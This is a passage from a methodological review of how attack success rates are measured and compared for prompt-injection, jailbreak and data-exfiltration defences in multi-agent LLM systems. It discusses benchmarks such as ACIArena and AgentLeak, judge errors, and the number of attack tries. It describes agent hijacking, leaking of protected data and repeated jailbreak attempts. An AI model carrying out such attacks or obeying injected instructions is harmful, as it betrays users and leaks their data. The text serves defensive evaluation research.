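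But the utility scores are averages over the same benchmarks, and they mix completed tasks, correct answers and the share of required tools that the agents called. FIDES failed only because of OverThink, where its accuracy on harmless questions was 49.1%, compared with 81.3% for the undefended agent. It met the minimum on the other five benchmarks. Over the four multi-agent benchmarks, the two defences average almost the same, at 41.0% for MAS-Guard and 40.4% for FIDES (again calculated here). A firm with a similar workload on GPT-5.6-Terra could reasonably prefer FIDES. The choice is harder with Grok-4.3, where FIDES's utility over those four benchmarks was about nine points lower than MAS-Guard's.

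The utility minimum is also more lenient on benchmarks with fewer harmless cases, because the confidence interval is wider. ACIArena has 99 harmless cases, so a defence could lower utility from 80.8% to 72.0% and still pass. The utility loss that the criterion allows therefore differs between benchmarks.

These scores cover only runs without an attack. In one ASB case, MAS-Guard, ToolSafe and Delimiter all kept the malicious tool from running, so each scored 0 for attack success. Delimiter's agent also completed one of the user's two requested steps, while MAS-Guard blocked the whole request before any tool ran.

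### Relative reductions

Absolute rates differ between studies, but a relative reduction, such as "cuts attack success by half", is measured against each study's own baseline. Relative reductions can be compared between studies that count diversions and studies that count completed attacks only if a fixed share of diverted runs goes on to complete the attack. In that case, a defence that halves diversions also halves completed attacks. But the share isn't always fixed. In *WASP*, a change that cut diversions of o1 by a third barely reduced its completed attacks.

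When the studies count different units, the relative reduction changes with the unit. This table assumes that the messages, or the votes, are independent:

| Event counted | Without the defence | With the defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given message is harmful | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| At least one of 20 messages is harmful | 98.8% | 87.8% | 11% |
| A given agent casts a harmful vote | 30% | 15% | 50% |
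| At least three of five agents cast a harmful vote | 16.3% | 2.7% | 84% |

A defence that halves the rate of harmful messages could therefore look almost useless in a paper that counts runs with any harmful message. The two measures fall by nearly the same proportion if harmful messages are rare. For example, halving a 1% message rate lowers the share of runs with any harmful message from 18.2% to 9.5%, a reduction of 48%. In a paper that counts group decisions, a defence that halves harmful votes could look excellent.

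Relative reductions also differ between experiments that use similar units. *G-Safeguard* reported that its defence cut the success rate of attacks on agents' tools from 36.54% to 2.96%, a 92% reduction. *SAIGuard* tested the same defence against tool attacks. The rate fell from 59.27% to 14.55% (75%) with agents in a chain, and from 45.01% to 18.55% (59%) with agents in a tree. The two papers may have used different models and tasks, which could explain part of the gap between them, but within *SAIGuard*, rearranging the agents was enough to change the reduction.

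A relative reduction doesn't show how many attacks a defence stopped. MAS-Guard's overall rate fell by about 22 points with both GPT-5.6-Terra and Grok-4.3, which is a reduction of 82.3% for one model and 71.5% for the other. On OmniLeak with GPT-5.6-Terra, the rate fell from 0.1% to 0.0%, which could be called a 100% reduction even though the drop was only about 0.1 points.

### Comparisons within one study

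The safest comparisons are between conditions that the same researchers tested in the same way, and 39 of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited contain at least one such comparison. When the cases, judge and success rule stay the same, errors that affect both conditions equally distort the comparison less. The cause of a difference can still be unclear, because in many systems changing one part alters several others. For example, connecting the agents differently can also change how many messages they send.

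*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) is designed to isolate the effect of a message. It freezes everything that happened before the message reaches the agent that will act on it, then runs that agent with the real message, with the message hidden, and with a placebo in the same format. If the agent behaves unsafely only with the real message, the cause must be its content, because the earlier steps are identical and the placebo controls for receiving a message at all. Rerunning the whole system each time could change what the earlier agents write, and those changes would be mixed with the effect of the message.

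### Systems rerun on one harness

Systems from different papers can be compared by rerunning them all on one test harness, the software that feeds them the cases and records the results. Kachuee and colleagues did this for all nine defences, so the defences' rates can be ranked within a single benchmark, although the average over benchmarks is hard to interpret. For example, FIDES has a lower rate than MAS-Guard on ACIArena (1.2% against 11.0%) but a higher one on ASB (39.3% against 13.2%).

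*SAIGuard* tests *G-Safeguard* and a similar defence, BlindGuard, in the same harness. When the agents are arranged in a tree, the two defences have almost the same average attack success rate over four types of attack, at 18.57% for *G-Safeguard* and 18.86% for BlindGuard. *G-Safeguard* has the lower rate for attacks on tools (18.55% against 22.58%), and BlindGuard has the lower rate for attacks on memory (38.44% against 42.45%). An operator whose agents have no shared memory therefore has a reason to prefer *G-Safeguard* that the averages don't show.

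Papers that use the same benchmark may still run it in different harnesses, which makes their figures hard to compare. The *AgentLeak* paper reported a 79.9% attack success rate on models from 2024. Kachuee and colleagues ran *AgentLeak* without a defence and got 23.1% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 42.8% with Grok-4.3. Newer models may well leak less, but they also monitored only four of the benchmark's seven channels, so the two papers alone can't show how much of the drop is due to the models.

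Systems tested in the same harness can still receive different information. For each *AgentLeak* case, MAS-Guard had a written policy listing which data fields the agents could and couldn't share. Kachuee and colleagues say that MAS-Guard's result should be read as the enforcement of a fully specified privacy contract. The general-purpose filters in the comparison appear to have had no such list. The result is therefore more relevant to a firm that can write these lists than to one that can't.

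The model's provider may also be protecting the system. *ChannelGuard* (2026) presents a defence for multi-agent systems and tests five models in more than 5,700 runs. Against attacks through tools and memory, GPT-5's protection came largely from a filter applied by the cloud provider Azure, while Claude and Llama mainly resisted the attacks themselves. Rerunning GPT-5 without Azure's filter might therefore produce a much higher attack success rate, which a reader could mistake for a change in the model.

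### Old logs under a new rule

If researchers keep the records of their runs, they or others can later apply a different success rule without rerunning the agents, and the conclusion may well stay the same. In *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work over long periods, the scoring program expected 20 answers in a form that no model produced in full. The researchers corrected the expected values for 19 of them and rescored the saved records. This changed 39 of 600 scores, but the models' ranking within each type of risk stayed the same.

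*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests the safety of agents in companies, rescored all 20,022 archived runs and then tried treating 35 disclosures of support-ticket data differently. The different treatment raised the pooled safety score from 0.880 to 0.885 and did not change the ranking.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a case in which rescoring did change the conclusion. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers questions from documents it has looked up, and an attacker has planted false passages among them. They tested single models, mainly Llama 3 8B, not multi-agent systems. They saved the answers to 100 questions from each of two sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with and without each defence.

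They scored the same answers under two rules. One counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's false claim anywhere in its text. The other asks GPT-4o-mini whether the answer endorses that claim. These are the results with one planted passage:

| Question set and defence | Contains the false claim | Endorses the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no defence | 60 | 35 |
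| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG made no difference under the text-matching rule but cut successful attacks by more than two thirds under the endorsement rule. On Natural Questions, it did slightly worse than KeywordAgg under the text-matching rule and much better under the endorsement rule.

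The text-matching rule counted some of TrustRAG's warnings to users as successful attacks. On HotpotQA, the defence appeared to prevent 20 successful attacks and introduce 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the new successes. In the other 14 apparent successes, the answer mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

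The judge was unsure about some answers, including nine without a defence and ten with TrustRAG on HotpotQA. Even if all ten of these TrustRAG answers endorsed the false claim and none of the nine undefended ones did, fewer answers would endorse it with TrustRAG (21) than without a defence (35).

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and others in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. A comparison that took one model's figure from each judge could make either model look safer.

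Two scoring methods can also produce similar totals while counting different responses as successes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses and found attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human reviewers had found 48 successes (4.6%). OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 (5.6%), but only 13 of those were among the reviewers' 48. The two percentages alone would have made the tool look fairly accurate.

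## What should a study report so that others can compare its results?

Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the available records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. They also found that many papers define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the released code often leaves out the calculation. Readers can't work out the missing details themselves, since only the original researchers know how many tries each goal received or which runs timed out.

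### Fuller names for the rates

Yang and colleagues propose replacing the term "ASR" with names that state the unit, such as per-message ASR, per-principal ASR (a principal is their word for an agent or other participant) and per-run ASR. In the consultancy's 100 runs, these names would distinguish the 15% of messages that contained protected material from the 60% of runs in which it reached the writer. They wouldn't distinguish that 60% from the 8% of runs in which the material reached the attacker, because both are per-run rates. Yang and colleagues therefore also want each study to define the event it counts and report how it ran the system and verified success.

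Their three names leave out the goal, which is the usual unit in jailbreak research. Chouldechova and colleagues find even "attack success" misleading in that field. "Delivered leaks per goal, best of five tries" is a clumsy name, but giving both rates names like that would keep readers from mistaking the consultancy's 30% for its 8%.

For attacks that spread, Yang and colleagues recommend measuring each stage between the point where the attacker's influence enters and the verified consequence. Which stages matter depends on the attack. Suppose a competitor's system also leaks in eight of 100 runs:

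| Stage reached | Consultancy | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes contain protected material | 60 runs | 10 runs |
| Writer tries to mail it out | 12 runs | 9 runs |
| It arrives outside | 8 runs | 8 runs |

The consultancy's researcher is careless, but its writer mailed out the material in only 12 of those 60 runs. The competitor's researcher rarely passes anything on, but its writer nearly always mails out what it gets. The two firms need different fixes, and readers could not tell this if the study reported only 8% for each.

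Stage counts still don't prove that the notes caused the mail, since the writer may have found the customer list in a shared folder. Yang and colleagues recommend recording a graph of which events depended on which, then testing the suspected path by replaying the run or removing a step. They found such a graph in only one of the 20 works in their audit that examined full records.

### Mistakes that better reporting would catch

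Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for studies whose rates are meant for comparison. Each would have prevented a mistake that they found in published work or showed to be possible:

| Recommendation | Mistake it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Define precisely what the rate measures | Claiming that a system is safe when the study counted only refusals |
| Choose underlying quantities that make sense to compare | Setting the best of 392 responses against a single response |
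| Check that complying with each test request would be a violation | Counting advice on dating apps as harmful |
| Report the judge's errors for each system and each attack method | Ranking a system as less safe because the judge misreads its safe answers |

If the judge's errors differ a lot between systems, they advise correcting the rates statistically.

Nguyen and colleagues add that a study should state how many responses, searches and outside model calls each attack could use. They compared two methods on Vicuna, one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario and one that rewrites it repeatedly. When the fictional scenario was limited to one response and rewriting could use up to 25, rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the fictional scenario. When both could use at most five, the fictional scenario had a success rate of 66%, compared with 16% for rewriting.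 The second test also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of tries, which would show where one method overtakes the other.

They also recommend giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues did when they retested the baseline. When Llama 2 was given each of 50 plain requests once, it gave no useful harmful answers. With 100 tries per request, 25 of the 50 (50%) counted as successes under the quality score, and about 42% did in an informal reading by hand.

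The judge's false alarms also add up over repeated tries. If the judge independently marks 1% of failed responses as successes, 39.5% of goals would count as successes after 50 failed tries each. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best response, and not only on single responses.

### ACIArena

Shared software can enforce some of this. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, built a benchmark for attacks in which one compromised agent influences the others, with a fixed interface for each of its five parts:

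- **Agent** holds a model's settings, memory and tools.
- **MAS** (multi-agent system) sets up the agents, runs their exchanges and produces the final answer.
- **Task** contains the question, the correct answer and a test of whether the system solved it.
- **Attack** changes chosen agents or their messages and contains its own test of success.
- **Executor** runs the tasks and decides when attacks and defences act.

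A researcher who writes a new defence to fit these interfaces can run it on the existing cases and systems.

The benchmark has 1,356 cases, each of which pairs a harmless task in maths, coding, science or medicine with one of 28 attacks. The attacker wants to make the system do something else (hijacking), fail (disruption) or expose confidential data (exfiltration). An and colleagues converted six existing systems to the common format. They report benign utility, attack success rate and utility under attack, all based on the system's final response.

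A program scores 771 cases by searching for a fixed string, and a language model judges the other 585 cases, all of them disruption. In the published examples, hijacking succeeds if the final response contains a particular web address, and exfiltration succeeds if it contains a test access key. The string search would therefore count a response that quotes the address in a warning as a successful attack, but would not count a key that passes between the agents and stays out of the final response.

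An and colleagues also try to measure how attacks spread, with a Propagation Vulnerability Index (PVI):

$$\text{PVI}=\sum_{a}\frac{L_a}{\sum_b L_b}\,\text{ASR}_a$$

Here ASRₐ is the success rate when agent a is the malicious one, and L is the smallest number of steps from that agent to the final response. Distant agents get more weight because their influence has to pass through more steps. If malicious agents one, two and three steps away succeed 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the index is 25%. If the order is reversed, it is 41.7%, although the plain average is 33.3% both times. The index still relies on final responses, so a study needs stage counts to show which of the agents in between accepted the attacker's instruction.

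These are the results for coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Benign utility | Hijacking succeeds | Disruption succeeds | Exfiltration succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 14.4% | 20.3% | 59.1% | 26.0% |
| AgentVerse | 57.8% | 48.1% | 45.8% | 80.5% |
| AutoGen | 51.1% | 80.8% | 90.9% | 77.6% |
| Self Consistency | 52.8% | 95.0% | 76.9% | 80.0% |
| MetaGPT | 51.1% | 100% | 88.9% | 80.2% |
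| LLM Debate | 54.4% | 100% | 86.7% | 80.2% |

AgentVerse resists disruption best but leaks the most, so an average over the three goals would misrepresent it. CAMEL looks safest on hijacking and exfiltration, but An and colleagues attribute its low rates to poor ability, since it may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions.

An and colleagues' study still has some reporting problems. Its margins of error come from three repeated runs at temperature zero. CAMEL's benign utility in maths was 41.03% ± 0.00, which fits 16 correct answers to 39 tasks in every run. The margin is zero because the answers barely changed between runs, but 16 of 39 is compatible with a rate of about 27% to 57% on a wider set of similar maths tasks. The study's judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 98% of 50 attacked tasks, but An and colleagues had left those tasks out of the benchmark, and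 the check doesn't give the judge's errors for each system.

A defence that does well in one paper can do poorly when another study tests it in a common harness. *G-Safeguard* did well in its own paper, but it cut hijacking of AutoGen on coding tasks only from 92.8% to 67.2% and lowered benign utility from 57.8% to 40.0%. An and colleagues attribute this to its designers' assumption that agents have identical profiles and vote on the answer. Their own defence, ACI-Sentinel, keeps only the parts of each agent's output that the task needs, and they report that it beat every other defence they tested. Kachuee and colleagues, however, compared nine defences on six benchmarks with a newer model, and ACI-Sentinel had the highest overall attack success rate.

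ACIArena is not compatible with other extensible benchmarks. Yang and colleagues compare it with RiskLab, which has a registry for adding risk detectors, and A2ASecBench, which uses a language model to fit attack descriptions to different systems. Each benchmark has its own formats for tasks, records, attacks and success tests, so moving a component from one to another requires a tested adapter. Studies that use ACIArena may also use different parts of it. For example, Kachuee and colleagues ran 1,000 of its 1,356 attack cases.

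### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance is more detailed on testing what models can do than on testing attacks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run automated tests.

NAAIMES wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before testing, and to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators should also check automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample. They should choose a number of test items and repeated trials that balances statistical power against cost, but NAAIMES sets no minimum. The document doesn't cover adversarial testing, refusal testing or agent evaluations,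 so it has no rule for reporting attack success together with utility.

For agents, it refers evaluators to sources including *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft covers language models and agent systems, and one of its three sections deals with analysing and reporting results. Its practices are voluntary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which wrote the draft, took comments until the end of March 2026 and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation.

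NIST advises testing agent hijacking, its name for prompt injection against agents, with attacks developed for the system under test. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but its measured attack success rate rose sharply when the testers wrote new attacks for it. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary of the same work, adds that repeating the attacks raised average success from 57% to 80%, and recommends reporting results separately for each type of task. Two independent tries, each with a 57% chance of success, would succeed at least once 81.5% of the time, so readers need to know how many tries the testers made to interpret the 80%.

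NIST recommends using explicit statistical models to quantify uncertainty. Researchers tested such models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The statistical models estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. The same approach would suit attack goals, which also differ in difficulty.

### A template, filled in for one study

Suppose the consultancy tests a rule that lets the writer send mail only to addresses the client has supplied. It runs the original 100 attacks with and without the rule, along with 100 harmless tasks each way. All of these figures are invented, and where an entry has two, the first is without the rule:

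| Item to report | The consultancy's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The rule reduces leaks of protected material to outsiders |
| System | Three agents, with their instructions, connections, tool permissions, model versions and settings |
| Attacker | Controls one web page and doesn't know about the rule |
| Success event | Protected material arrives at an address the client did not supply, at any time in the run |
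| Cases and tries | 20 goals, five tries each |
| Main rate, chosen before the test | Delivered leaks per run: 8 of 100, then 1 of 100 |
| Rate per goal, best of five | 6 of 20, then 1 of 20 |
| Stages | Leaking notes 60, then 58; attempted mails 12, then 11; delivered 8, then 1 |
| Interrupted runs | 20, then 18, all included in the 100 |
| Judge | A program reads the mail log. A model flags notes; in hand-checked samples it missed 2 of 30 leaks, then 3 of 30, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean notes both times |
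| Benign utility | 80 of 100 briefings delivered, then 76 |
| Utility under attack | 62 of 100 briefings delivered, then 60 |
| False alarms | With the rule, a legitimate mail blocked in 7 of 100 harmless runs |
| Released records | All 400 runs, using dummy customer data, with the judge's version and instructions |

Readers who prefer to leave out interrupted runs can calculate 8 of 80 and 1 of 82 from the reported numbers. The stage counts show that the agents behaved almost the same with and without the rule, which only blocked the last step. Readers can see from the attacker entry that the result may not hold against someone who knows about the rule and gets an address onto the client's list.

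The per-goal entries are also a reason for caution about the drop from eight leaks to one. If the remaining leak is on one of the original six goals, only five goals changed. Even if the rule had no effect, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way.

### Checking two papers against each other

Two published figures for GPT-4o-mini look almost identical. In *AgentLeak*, 75.4% of runs leaked data through at least one measured channel, and in *ACIArena*, exfiltration from AutoGen succeeded in 77.6% of coding cases. A reader can check whether they belong side by side in these steps:

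1. Write out both fractions in words. The *AgentLeak* figure is the share of ordinary runs in which a private field that the task didn't need appeared in a message, shared memory or the final output. The *ACIArena* figure is the share of attacked cases in which the final response contained the test key.
2. Look for a matching event elsewhere in the papers. *AgentLeak* also gives a rate for final outputs alone, which is 41.2% for this model. That is closer to what *ACIArena* counts.
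3. Compare the attackers. The 41.2% comes from runs without one, so the gap to 77.6% mixes the effect of the attack with differences in the tasks and the agents. *AgentLeak* does have a rate for attacked runs, but it pools leaks through any channel.
4. Match the number of tries and the excluded cases, using the records for each goal where the papers supply them.
5. Ask whether plausible judge errors could produce the gap.
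6. Compare the gap with the uncertainty, counting goals as well as runs.
7. Put the utility figures beside the attack success rates.

The *AgentLeak* and *ACIArena* figures fail at the third step, so they can't be compared with each other, whatever the remaining steps show. A reader can still use each paper's own comparisons, such as *AgentLeak*'s finding that GPT-4o leaked less than GPT-4o-mini in final outputs. Comparing AutoGen with *AgentLeak*'s two-agent system would require running both on the same cases.

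### Can one definition cover leaks, harmful content and sabotage?

A single success criterion may not fit every kind of harm, and Nguyen and colleagues say that a definition for one type shouldn't be assumed to suit another. Help with a dangerous activity may do damage only if it is correct and usable, whereas a harassing message can do harm just by existing. The harm from a leak depends on who receives the data, and sabotage can only be judged by comparison with an unattacked run.

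The objection rules out a universal success rule, and any average that treats hijacking, disruption and exfiltration as the same event. On *ACIArena*'s coding tasks, a defence called Sandwich, which repeats the original task to the agents, cut the success rate of hijacking attacks on MetaGPT from 79.4% to 10.0% and of disruption attacks from 79.6% to 0%. But the success rate of exfiltration attacks rose from 60.4% to 71.6%. The average of the three fell from 73.1% to 27.2%, so a firm worried about leaks that relied on the average would have picked a defence that made leaks more common.

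Studies of different kinds of harm can still share a reporting format. Each kind of harm needs its own entry for what counts as success, but every study can report its unit, tries, attacker, judge and utility in the same way. *ACIArena* already works like this, with one interface for attacks and a separate success test in each attack. Readers can then compare results on leaks without mixing in results on sabotage.

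### A common benchmark or several named rates

A common benchmark is the easiest option for readers. Someone choosing between two defences can look up results obtained on the same cases with the same judge, without working through seven steps. Its drawbacks are limits on what it can measure and how long it stays useful.

Fixed attacks go out of date, as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests showed. When An and colleagues optimised hijacking attacks against ACI-Sentinel, the success rate on AutoGen rose from 6.7% to 36.7%. Updating the attacks solves this, but older and newer scores can then no longer be compared. NAAIMES warns that automated grading can also lead evaluators to favour tasks a machine can score. An and colleagues left out open-ended work such as creative writing because its grading varies, so their benchmark provides little evidence about a firm whose agents write briefings.

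Reporting several named rates and releasing the logs lets researchers choose measures that fit their system, and lets others apply a different success rule later. This takes more work. Logs of real work contain private data, and logs of successful attacks may contain harmful material or working attack prompts, so somebody has to remove or restrict these. Restricting access protects people, but then fewer readers can check the figures. Logs also cover only what the study ran, so if it tried each goal once, rescoring can't show what would have happened in ten tries.

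Measuring several rates also gives researchers more chances to find a flattering one. If a defence has no effect and a study tests six independent rates, each with a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, there is a 26.5% chance that at least one will. Choosing the main rate before the test and publishing all the others reduces this risk.

For now, named rates with logs are the better minimum, because a study that publishes them can still join a common benchmark later, while a single benchmark score can't be broken down into separate rates afterwards. A common benchmark is worth maintaining where many defences address the same kind of attack, such as leaks through final answers. A study meant only to show that a failure is possible needs neither. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such tests are useful without any rate, and a single run in which the customer list leaves the firm is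 enough reason to fix the system.
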